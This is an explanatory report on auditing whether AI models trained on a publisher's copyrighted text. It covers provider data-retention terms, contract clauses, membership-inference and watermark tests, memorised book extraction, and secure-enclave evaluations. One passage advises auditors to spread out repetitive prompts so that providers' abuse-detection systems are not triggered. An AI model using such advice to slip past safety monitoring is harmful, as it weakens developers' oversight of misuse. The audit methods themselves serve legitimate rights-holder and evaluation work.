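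Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and it doesn't cover every feature. Passages that an auditor uploads as a file or runs through the evaluation endpoint may remain in storage even when it is on. With written notice, OpenAI can also stop applying zero data retention to a model for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

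Anthropic has moved in the other direction for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has stored their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Claude Fable 5.2. Older Claude models remain available with zero data retention, but they may not be the ones a publisher wants to audit. When OpenAI previewed a system for monitoring misuse without storing customers' text itself, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasted the two companies' policies.

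The contrast has since narrowed, because Anthropic is offering some eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for a limited time, for "their own internal business applications". Anthropic can withdraw the offer, and testing whether it used content without a license may not count as such an application.

Customers of Google's cloud platform must take several steps to get zero data retention. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, they must turn off caching, which otherwise holds data for up to 24 hours, and set one of the platform's interfaces not to store conversations. They must also avoid the standard connection to Google Search, because Google keeps queries derived from prompts for up to three days and offers no way to turn this off. An auditor who has signed the right contract could still miss one of these steps.

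### Exceptions that an audit can trigger

Feedback buttons can undo an opt-out in ChatGPT and Gemini as well as in Claude. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If a Gemini app user with activity switched off submits feedback, Google can collect the previous 24 hours of chats, so reporting one wrong headline could give Google a full day of test passages. Auditors can avoid this by recording ratings in their own spreadsheet instead.

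Safety systems are harder to avoid, because a thorough audit can look like an attack. Anthropic says it stores prompts partly to catch people who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt to try to get past the model's safeguards. An auditor testing how the wording of a request affects recitation does almost the same thing. Anthropic may analyse consumer conversations flagged for safety review and use them to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user declined training. A rights holder in a dispute could therefore reveal both the text and the failure report to the developer. No developer publishes how often licensing tests trigger these systems, so auditors should at least spread out repetitive prompts and keep unpublished text out of them.

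Courts can override deletion promises too. In May 2025, in the case brought by the Times, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In an earlier copy of *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI warned that "recent legal developments" might affect retention of data from certain services. The obligation to keep saving new output ended that September. The order was meant to preserve evidence and gave OpenAI no new right to train on anything. But under it, a publisher with no part in the lawsuit could have deleted its test chats and still left copies on OpenAI's servers, a risk that doesn't apply to text a provider never stores.

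The cloud company between the auditor and the developer may be a fourth party. When customers use Google's cloud to reach the main GPT models or Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Google stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days unless the customer has an approved exemption. Google doesn't train on this data. For Claude Fable 5, Google also requires customers to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic tells customers that data retained on Google's cloud "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform). Both could be true if Anthropic inspects the data on Google's cloud, but an auditor trying to keep text from Anthropic should get a written answer before sending any.

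Search tools add another recipient for the text. According to older Microsoft documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, searches the web by writing a query and sending it to Bing. That query might include a distinctive sentence from an unpublished book, so the auditor needs to find out which companies receive the text and under what terms.

### Jacovi and colleagues' rules, and whether to refuse

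The most direct advice on these choices comes from benchmark research. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) advise testers to assume that a developer has trained on any test data it could have trained on, whether crawlers found the data on the web or people sent it to a closed model. Under this strict assumption, a single API call without a training exclusion compromises the data for all models belonging to the API's owner and its affiliates, and for any model built from a compromised model's weights or trained on its outputs.

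They then give testers three rules:

- Encrypt test data before publishing it, for example in a password-protected archive, and attach a licence that forbids adapted copies. The key can sit next to the file, because the aim is to stop automatic crawlers, not determined people. Prompts that contain worked examples need the same treatment.
- Refuse to send test data to a closed model until its owner offers a training exclusion. In the meantime, use cheaper material intended for a single test, such as synthetic variants of the data, and accept a less reliable result.
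- Avoid data that appears online with its answer. If a test asks whether a product review is favourable, for instance, the model may remember the star rating that was printed beside it. Testers who take material from the web should publish its original context so that others can check for this.

The encryption rule works for licensing audits as it stands. The rule about online answers doesn't, because a licensing auditor is looking for items the model may have been trained on, which a benchmark writer would throw out.

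The presumption of contamination also needs adapting. It is more useful for planning the next audit than for judging past training, because applying it to the past would mean declaring every developer guilty before the test began. Once a passage has gone to a developer without an exclusion from training, the auditor should stop treating it as unseen and certainly shouldn't use it as held-out text.

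The refusal rule was demanding in 2023, when Google's Bard chatbot offered no way to exclude inputs from training. Developers have since met much of the demand, probably more because business customers wanted confidentiality than because researchers stayed away. Today an auditor who follows the rule would mostly have to avoid consumer apps with training turned on, and Google's free API quota in countries where its European terms don't apply. That is a reasonable minimum precaution for any passage that isn't already public.

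Refusal is a weak response to a hostile developer, though. Jacovi and colleagues assume sincere actors who want clean test data as much as the testers do, and they leave strategies against adversaries to others. A developer who wants credible benchmark scores is worse off when testers stay away, but one who trained on pirated books loses nothing if the books' authors decline to investigate. If every rights holder followed the rule, the developers with the worst terms would be the least likely to be audited.

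Substituting single-use synthetic articles doesn't solve this, because they can't show whether a model trained on the real ones. A better compromise is to decide passage by passage what to withhold. A developer that offers no exclusion from training gets only widely circulated text, and the rest is held for a route with better terms or a court-ordered inspection.

### What to put in an audit agreement

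Some audits need the developer's permission as well as its promise not to train. Google's API terms forbid customers to extract "the underlying data" of its services, which could cover a test for memorised articles. They also forbid customers to "analyze" the API's answers based on search results, which an audit of citations has to do. An agreement should explicitly allow the tests and bar the developer from suspending the auditor's account for running them.

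A publisher that is licensing its archive can ask for this in the licence while negotiating it, when it has the most bargaining power. Negotiation can change the standard terms. Google, for instance, exempts cloud customers with a master agreement from routine abuse logging of prompts to its ordinary models. The following suggested clauses address gaps in the public terms and don't come from a published contract.

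- A purpose limit. The developer may use the prompts to answer them and for nothing else. The clause should name training, evaluation, filter design and the selection of other data, because a bare promise not to train would still allow the last three.
- Affiliates. The promise has to bind parent companies, subsidiaries, contractors and cloud hosts. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), for example, defines "OpenAI" to include its affiliates. That doesn't settle which companies a separate audit contract binds, so the contract should list them.
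- Derived data. Summaries, synthetic examples, safety scores and anonymised copies should fall under the same limits as the original passages. Otherwise the developer could delete an article and keep a set of training questions written from it.
- Deletion. The developer should delete everything by a fixed date, including backups, and confirm it in writing. If it is also the auditor's opponent in court, the lawyers will need to reconcile this with its duty to preserve evidence.
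- Inspection. The rights holder, or an expert both sides accept, should be able to examine access logs and the lists of data that went into later training. Anthropic already records each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation from its most capable models, in a log that reviewers can't alter, and offers some customers their own access logs. A log of human readers would not necessarily show an automated job copying the text, so the clause should cover both.
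- A remedy. Removing a passage from a trained model is difficult, and deletion comes too late. The contract can set a payment for each passage the developer misuses. Both sides should also sign a dated list of everything the auditor sent, so that a later court can tell which passages the developer received through the audit.

All of these clauses lower q, the chance that the prompts enter training, because they give a developer reasons to keep the text away from its training data. They can't settle it, because the auditor usually can't check whether the developer kept its word. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the developer will respect the agreement, in which case it has a 0.5 percent chance of training on the prompts by accident, and a 5 percent chance that it will ignore the agreement, in which case it has a 50 percent chance of training on them. Then

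q = 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent. The inputs are invented, but some five-sixths of the result comes from the possibility that the developer ignores the agreement. Better safeguards against accidents would hardly change it. Inspection might, if the developer thinks it could get caught, and so might a technical barrier such as a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read.

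### When the safer route tests a different product

An API protects the text better than a consumer app, but the auditor may no longer be testing what the public uses. Google bases some answers in the Gemini app on search results and can personalise them using past chats and connected services. On the API, the customer has to turn search on. A publisher could find that the API fails to identify any of its articles while the app summarises them for readers every day.

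Whether to test the model through the API or through the assistant depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on an archive is better off without search, because a correct answer can then only come from the model or the prompt. OpenAI also offers dated versions of some models on its API, so the auditor can repeat the test on the same version. But if a licence requires the assistant to link every extract to the publisher's site, only a test of the assistant will show whether it does.

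A business account is sometimes a good compromise. ChatGPT Business has a chat interface and excludes customer data from training by default, though an administrator's settings may change how it behaves. Microsoft's workplace assistant is a weaker substitute for the consumer Copilot, because it is a separate product that can also draw on an organisation's own files.

Auditors can check for a mismatch between the consumer app and the API with a small test. They could submit 20 passages that are already free online to the app, in temporary chats with personalisation off, and to the API, with search on and then off. If the app and the API with search give similar answers, the auditor can use the API for the more sensitive passages with some confidence. If the answers differ, the API results are still evidence about the model, but the publisher shouldn't present them as a finding about the app.

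## Choosing a test that sends little of the work

Good access terms make it less likely that a developer will train on audit prompts. An auditor can also choose a membership test that puts less of the work into the prompts, and tests differ greatly in how much they need. One common test sends every passage in full 24 times. Another sends none of the work, but the owner has to prepare for it before publication, and it needs a kind of access that closed models seldom offer.

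Tests also differ in how well they guard against false accusations. The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that a test wrongly flags. A test controls this rate if the auditor can set a ceiling in advance, say 1 percent, and show that it holds. Many papers report only the AUROC (or AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A high AUROC in one experiment does not limit the chance of wrongly accusing a particular developer.

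### Picking the original out of four versions

*DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns the membership test into a multiple-choice quiz. The auditor takes passages of roughly 64, 128 or 256 tokens from a book (about 34 per book in the paper's benchmark) and has another language model paraphrase each one three times. The suspect model must then pick the verbatim text from among the original and its three paraphrases. Models tend to favour certain answer letters, so the auditor repeats the question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A book looks suspicious if the model picks the original much more often than it does for books published after its training ended.

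The quiz needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed commercial models. On such models it identified suspect books with 72 percent accuracy on average, compared with about 4 percent for earlier methods. People who took the same quiz did poorly on both old and new books, which suggests that the originals were not easy to spot.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used the quiz for something very close to a licensing audit. They tested OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that one of them founded. Each book has some free preview text, and the rest is behind a paywall.

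For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 82 percent on paywalled text and 64 percent on the previews. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 54 percent on paywalled text and 64 percent on the previews, and for the small GPT-4o Mini it was close to chance on both. The study concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on the paywalled books. It found all of the books in LibGen, a pirate library that is one possible source.

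This 2025 result rests on few books and a model that is now old. The 95 percent confidence interval for the paywalled text runs from 0.60 to 0.96, so GPT-4o did seem to recognise something. But the interval for the free previews, 0.36 to 0.93, overlaps it so much that the study can't establish that GPT-4o recognised the paywalled text better than the previews.

The suspect books are also older than the baseline books, and a model may be more familiar with older language even if it has never seen the book. Rosenblat and colleagues respond that GPT-4o Mini has the same training cutoff and shows no such effect. This weakens the objection, but a smaller model may also be worse at picking up dated language.

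Better models make the quiz harder to interpret. On books published after their training, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31 percent of the time, GPT-4o Mini 57 percent and GPT-4o 78 percent. The models could not have memorised these books, so the newer ones must have become good at telling human prose from machine paraphrase. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once this baseline passes 96 percent, the quiz may no longer detect a difference between individual paragraphs. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so an auditor should measure the baseline on freely available new text before sending anything valuable.

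The quiz also sends out more text than any other common test. The GPT-4o experiment used 8,997 paywalled paragraphs averaging 113 words, or about a million words in total, and sent each paragraph to OpenAI's API 24 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases, so Anthropic received the passages too. An auditor can avoid sending them to a second developer by writing the paraphrases with an open-weight model run privately. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that excerpts from the books might have entered OpenAI's training data through users' queries, and a careless audit could add text to the training data in the same way.

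Sending only a few passages weakens the result considerably. In the O'Reilly study, GPT-4o's AUROC on paywalled text fell from 0.82 for whole books to 0.64 for single paragraphs. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) tried the quiz on 600 single passages with GPT-3.5, and only about 58 percent of the passages the quiz flagged came from books labelled as training data. The quiz also doesn't control the false positive rate, because its results depend on whether the baseline books resemble the suspect ones.

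### Sending the beginning and holding back the rest

In a continuation test, the auditor sends the model the beginning of a passage, asks it to continue, and compares the output with the real ending on a private computer. From a 150-token passage, the auditor might send 50 tokens and keep 100. The developer never receives the ending unless the auditor types it in as a correction. The test needs only text output, with search switched off.

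A long match is strong evidence that a model trained on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) rejects most membership tests as proof but accepts this one, because a model has almost no chance of producing a long, unusual passage it never trained on. The paper cites rules of thumb: the matching output should be around 50 tokens or more, its wording should be hard to predict, and the prompt should be too short to copy from. A legal disclaimer or a famous quotation would not meet these conditions. The test gives no exact false positive rate, because nobody can list every plausible continuation of a sentence, but the rate should be tiny for two or three distinctive sentences.

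The test misses a lot, though, because a model may have trained on a work without memorising it, and filters can hide what it has memorised. An auditor who gets no recitation has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the developer used the work. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models 50-token beginnings from datasets known to be in or out of their training data. The average AUROC for distinguishing whole datasets that were in the training data from those that were not was 0.73, and for the two OLMo models it was barely above 0.5, which is chance.

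In Lau and colleagues' own method, the auditor sends the text of a document up to each of 16 positions and asks for the next token. The auditor then repeats each request with 100-token extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts usually improve the model's predictions if it was not trained on the document, but more often turn correct predictions into wrong ones if it has memorised the document. An audit of 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 calls. On the same 11 models, the AUROC rose to 0.95.

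Even a few calls can reveal a lot of text, because each one includes everything before the chosen position. A position near the end reveals nearly the whole document, and the extracts add pieces of three others. Auditors could reveal less by choosing only positions near the start of each document. In the experiments, these positions were less informative than the ones the method normally picks, but more informative than random ones.

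The method mostly failed on commercial models. It requires the auditor to write the start of the assistant's reply, which some providers no longer allow. With Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, 93 percent of the replies without extracts were in the assistant's own voice instead of continuing the document. The DeepSeek and Kimi models did continue it, but their scores on likely training data were close to those on text from 2026. Lau and colleagues call these audits exploratory and say that such evidence cannot by itself prove that a developer used specific data.

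### Comparing the work with held-out text

An auditor who can see token probabilities can send the text, record the loss and check whether it is unusually low, so the model doesn't have to recite anything. In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) did this for whole documents. They collected the probability of every token, adjusted it for how common the token is, and trained a classifier on documents known to be in or out of the training data of OpenLLaMA, an open model.

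The classifier's AUROC was 0.86 for books and 0.68 for scientific papers. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, it caught 64 percent of the books in the training data but only about 20 percent of the papers. With just 100 tokens per book, the AUROC for books fell to 0.62, so sending less text makes the test less accurate.

Dataset inference pools such weak signals over a whole collection. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* gives an unusually careful version, which scores the suspect documents and a set of held-out documents in the same way. A suspect document then gets the p-value

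p = (1 + c) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out documents and c is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect one. With 99 held-out documents, the smallest possible value is 1/100. If a publisher needs a list of works and not just a verdict on the collection, the framework can also limit the expected share of wrong entries. At a limit of 10 percent, a list of 50 works would contain about five false accusations at most, on average.

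These guarantees hold only if the held-out documents are comparable to suspect documents that the developer did not use, so that swapping one for another would not affect the scores. They also require a lot of text. The experiment on scientific papers used eight 1,024-token chunks from each paper, so 99 held-out papers alone would come to more than 800,000 tokens. The researchers ran their tests on open models, where using this much text does no harm.

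Comparable held-out text is hard to find. Articles from after the training cutoff mention later events, and official cutoffs are unreliable, since OpenAI and others acknowledge that some training data is newer. Unpublished drafts are less polished than the final version. Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate a subtler problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still have a lower loss on the real text than on the Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews, summaries and fan pages that use the real name. A low loss on the book therefore wouldn't prove that the model had trained on it.

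They argue that even with perfect held-out text, an auditor can't be sure of the test's false positive rate, because the auditor sees only one model. Half of all training runs without a certain article might give it a low loss by chance, while the held-out articles always get a high one. The auditor would then measure a false positive rate of zero and still accuse an innocent developer half the time. The example is extreme, but an outsider can't rule out milder versions without retraining the model.

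False positives caused by near-copies are much easier to demonstrate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained models on news that included syndicated or slightly edited versions of articles but not the articles themselves. A standard test, set to a false positive rate of 1 percent, flagged 99.7 percent of these absent articles as training data. It rarely flagged absent articles that had no near-copies in the training data. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem.

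The same signals showed, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the model had seen some version of the story. A news agency whose reports run in dozens of papers can therefore claim that a developer trained on a report "or a close copy of it", but it usually can't tell which copy.

Rewording has the opposite effect. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) ran nine membership tests on models fine-tuned on paraphrased text and found much weaker signals, although the models had kept the content. They conclude that membership tests alone are not enough to settle a copyright dispute. They also note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 ruling on the use of books for training, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model.

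### Planting a marker and ranking it

Most of these problems come from not knowing how the model would have behaved without the work. An owner can get around this by planting a marker (a random or invisible string) in the work before publishing it.

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, hides it in its articles and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures a model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never trained on the articles, nothing connects the model to the draw. The model might well give string number 412 the lowest loss for some odd reason of its own, but the chance that the publisher drew number 412 was one in 1,000. So if the published string beats all 999 others,

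p = (1 + 0) / (999 + 1) = 1/1000

The publisher could also accept any place in the top ten. For any given model, at most k of the K strings can rank in the top k, so the false positive rate is at most k/K, here 10/1,000 or 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every model that the draw did not influence, however the developer trained it, so the auditor doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

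The draw must be random, and the marker must not affect anything else the developer might collect. A random string hidden in a web page's code meets the second condition because reviews and fan fiction won't repeat it. The publisher should also record its choice with a third party before publication, or the developer can argue that the publisher picked the marker afterwards.

The figure of 1/1000 is the chance of such a result if the developer did not train on the marked text. It doesn't mean that the developer is 99.9 percent likely to have trained on it. If a publisher tests 50 models that were not trained on its marked text, it has up to a 5 percent chance of getting at least one such result.

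*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tested this idea by adding a random string to the end of every document in a collection. The audit measures the loss on the string alone, so the publisher sends no text from the work. In small models, marking more documents made the string easier to detect, with little further gain beyond about 200. Longer strings also helped, because the loss on random strings varies less when it is averaged over more tokens.

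The signal weakened as the training set grew but stayed strong if the model grew with it. The evidence from a large model comes from BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights and whose training data included many cryptographic hashes, the long random-looking codes that programmers use to identify files. The test reliably detected hashes that had occurred at least 90 times, a number that a poet would find much harder to reach than a newspaper would.

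The test that sends the least text requires the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, and major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to those probabilities. For now, the test suits open-weight models, or closed models whose developer cooperates or is under a court order.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers can't see the change, but this variant sends more of the work, because the audit measures the loss on up to 512 tokens that include the work's ordinary words. The signal also weakens when several owners use the same technique.

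Copyright traps, proposed in 2024, are sequences that an owner repeats many times within a document so that it is easier to detect whether a model trained on them. The original method set no limit on false positives, but an owner can add one by drawing the trap at random from a set of equally suitable candidates and ranking it against the rest. Readers may still notice a visible trap, and many authors would refuse to put one in a novel.

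*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes a test in which the owner makes two marked versions of each item, publishes one at random and keeps the other. If the developer didn't use the published versions, each has an even chance of scoring higher than the unpublished one. With ten items, the chance that every published version scores higher is then 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The owner can stop testing as soon as the evidence reaches a false positive rate chosen in advance. The test can work with any membership score, but the owner has to send both versions of each item, and with text that means sending the work.

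A marker also can't reveal training on works that were already in circulation when the owner added it. If cleaning or rewording removes the marker from the text, the test will not detect training on that text, although the limit on false accusations still holds. The developer will have seen all 1,000 strings after an audit, so the publisher should have a new set ready for its next articles.

### Invisible cues and replies

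*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a mark that works without probabilities. The mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, both built from a set of 121 characters that take up no space on the screen. The owner splits each document into alternating chunks and scatters most of the cue through one chunk, then the end of the cue and the reply through the next. A model that trains on enough of these documents learns that the reply follows the cue.

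To audit a model, the owner sends it a chunk containing the cue and checks whether the invisible reply appears in the output. The owner then repeats this with cues from unpublished marks in the same text and ranks the results as before. With 99 unpublished marks, the false positive rate is at most 1 percent.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two seven-billion-weight models on blog posts, poems or news, with 40 to 60 marked documents among 1,000. They detected 29 of the 30 marks. In more than 100,000 attempts, no unpublished mark produced its reply. The marks also survived posting to four websites and six standard procedures for cleaning training data.

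These results apply to fine-tuning, and the researchers make no such claim for pre-training.

The prompts also contain protected text, because visible words from the document surround the invisible cue. The cue chunks make up about half of each document, but the owner doesn't have to send them all. If each prompt brings out the reply with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that n prompts all fail is (1 − h)ⁿ. For one of the models, h was about 0.28 with 40 marked blog posts, so 15 prompts would all fail less than 1 percent of the time.

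### Using random strings that are already there

Some texts already contain random strings, such as hashes and shortened web addresses, which *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as markers. Anyone can generate more strings in the same format to take the place of the 999 unpublished markers. The owner therefore needs no private held-out text and can run the test on works published years ago.

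This test suits software manuals and technical forums much better than novels, which rarely contain a hash. The owner also has to check where else the string appears. If a thousand people shared a shortened link, the model may have been trained on any of their copies, so the result would show only that the model was trained on the link. A hash that appears only in one publisher's manual is much better evidence. As with planted markers, the string may have to occur many times to be detected.

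### The 200 passages again

The table compares three designs for a publisher auditing 200 paywalled passages of 150 tokens each. It uses the same invented probabilities as before, 10 percent that the prompts enter training and 50 percent that the developer already had the work. The multiple-choice quiz also uses the earlier baseline of 200 unpublished passages.

| Test | Protected tokens sent | Times each passage is sent | Exposure from suspect passages | Exposure from baseline |
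|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 60,000 | 24 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Continuation from the first 50 tokens | 10,000 | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| Random-string marker ranked against 999 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quiz exposes nine times as much of the work as the continuation test. The table understates the quiz's exposure because it omits the paraphrases and whatever is sent to the company that writes them. Using newly published free articles as the baseline would remove most of the 3,000 tokens but make the comparison less exact.

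Cue-and-reply marks would fall in between. Sending half of every passage would give an exposure of 750 tokens, and sending 15 half-passages would reduce it to about 56. But the publisher can use either kind of marker only if it planted one before the developer collected the text.

### Matching the test to the work

When a work is already public, sending its text in an audit does little harm, so the auditor can choose the test that gives the clearest result. Starting with the most elaborate test would be a mistake.

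## Testing where the developer cannot read the prompts

Some of the best membership tests need a lot of text, and others need probabilities that commercial services rarely provide. The amount of text matters much less if the developer never sees the prompts, because q in the exposure formula (the chance that the prompts enter training) then falls close to zero and the auditor can use a large N. How the auditor can keep the prompts from the developer depends mainly on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

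### Open weights on the auditor's own machine

If the weights are public, the auditor can copy them to a private computer, disconnect it from the internet and run any test. This exposes no text to the developer, not even unpublished text used as a baseline. The auditor can also see the probability the model assigns to every token.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models in this way. They cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every ten characters. For each window they calculated the chance that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would write the other 50 exactly. That chance is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens:

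P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P₅₀

If the model gives every token a probability of 90 percent, P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If it gives every token 50 percent, P is less than one in a quadrillion. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if P was at least 0.1 percent, meaning the model would write it out at least once in 1,000 tries on average. They could calculate P without generating any text, because a single pass over the window gives all 50 probabilities.

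*The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows, so each part of the book passes through the model about 40 times, assuming roughly four characters per token. Nobody should send an unpublished novel through a developer's API this way, but on a private machine the test takes only computing time.

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. The main exception, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book. It wrote out an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the opening words. All 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training, so a low score in this test is poor evidence that a developer left a book out.

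The largest open models need more hardware than most publishers own, and a company that rents out hardware can normally read what its customers run on it. A secure enclave can prevent this. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave across eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The article appeared on the blog of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave and has an interest in selling more. Still, the test shows that an auditor can keep text from the host even when running a very large model, and doesn't need the developer's permission.

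A company may train its open and closed models on different data, though, so a result for one may not hold for the other. A publisher that wants to test a closed model needs a computation that uses both its own text and the developer's weights.

### Three ways to test a closed model

*TRUCE* describes three ways to test a model without showing the developer the test material. The developer and the tester can give their material to a third party they both trust, or load it into an enclave. They can also use secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange random-looking messages to work out the model's answers together without either learning the other's data.

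The researchers measured how each affected the performance of Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, on a language test with 5,153 items. They used Nvidia H100 chips and timed ten samples of 100 tokens.

| Arrangement | Who has to be trusted | Time per item | Data moved for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | The third party | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | The hardware maker and the approved software | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
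| Encrypted computation | Each side to follow the protocol | 12.27 seconds | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1 percent to the running time, while encrypted computation took more than 200 times as long. At the same rate per item, encrypted computation on a publisher's 200 passages would take about 41 minutes and transfer some 7,700 gigabytes between the two sides. That might be tolerable for one important audit of a seven-billion-weight model, but current commercial models are far larger. The method also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which developers of closed models usually keep secret. The efficient versions further assume that both sides run the agreed code faithfully, which is hard to assume of a developer suspected of using pirated books.

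Having a third party run the test is the cheapest option and the closest to what courts already do when they appoint an expert. The obstacle is getting the weights. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving the unencrypted weights of a leading model in order to keep a benchmark secret. If the developer won't share its weights and the rights holder won't share its text, the enclave is the most practical of the three options.

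### How an enclave keeps data secret

An enclave is designed to protect a customer from the company that owns the computer. *Double Blind Evals* explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt all of the enclave's memory. Someone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only encrypted data, and the temporary key disappears when the enclave stops.

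Encryption alone doesn't tell the customer which program is running. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware, does. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the chip records its hash, which changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of hashes. Before uploading anything, the customer makes three checks:

- that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificates, so that it came from a genuine chip;
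- that the report contains a random number the customer has just supplied, so that it isn't an old report replayed;
- that every hash matches the software the customer agreed to.

The last check is useful only if someone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Otherwise the customer knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. Even a valid attestation won't stop prompts from leaking if the approved program includes a line that copies them to the developer.

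### How a double-blind evaluation works

*Double Blind Evals* extends this protection to two parties who use the same enclave and don't trust each other with their data. If only their data were secret, they could both read the program in advance, check its hash and upload the data. But the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading the answers may contain trade secrets.

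The researchers get around this by letting each side hide parts of its code. Even when a model's design is secret, its code consists largely of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send anything over a network. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code can't leak the prompts, without knowing what it computes.

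The procedure runs on PySyft, software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface, which accepts prompts and returns answers in the same form as the real model but contains nothing secret. The evaluator writes and debugs the test against it.
2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties request the attestation report and check it.
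4. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the prompts, each over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Both also upload their code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, except for the blacked-out parts, and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.
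7. The host shuts the enclave down, which destroys the memory key.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial run that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent transferring the files, running the computation and returning the results.

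In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google doesn't publish. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) explains that AILuminate keeps prompts in reserve to replace those already in use. The test used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. A publisher's closest equivalent would be an archive that no crawler has reached.

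The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditing organisation, ran the evaluation in an enclave on Google's cloud with a single H100 chip. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses in either test.

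According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI decrypted and graded the outputs itself, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score. The enclave protected the test items, while AVERI decided how much Google learned about the model's failures. A rights holder in a licensing dispute could choose to tell the developer much less. It would also need the right to use the result in court, which a safety evaluator does not need.

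### What the auditor still has to trust

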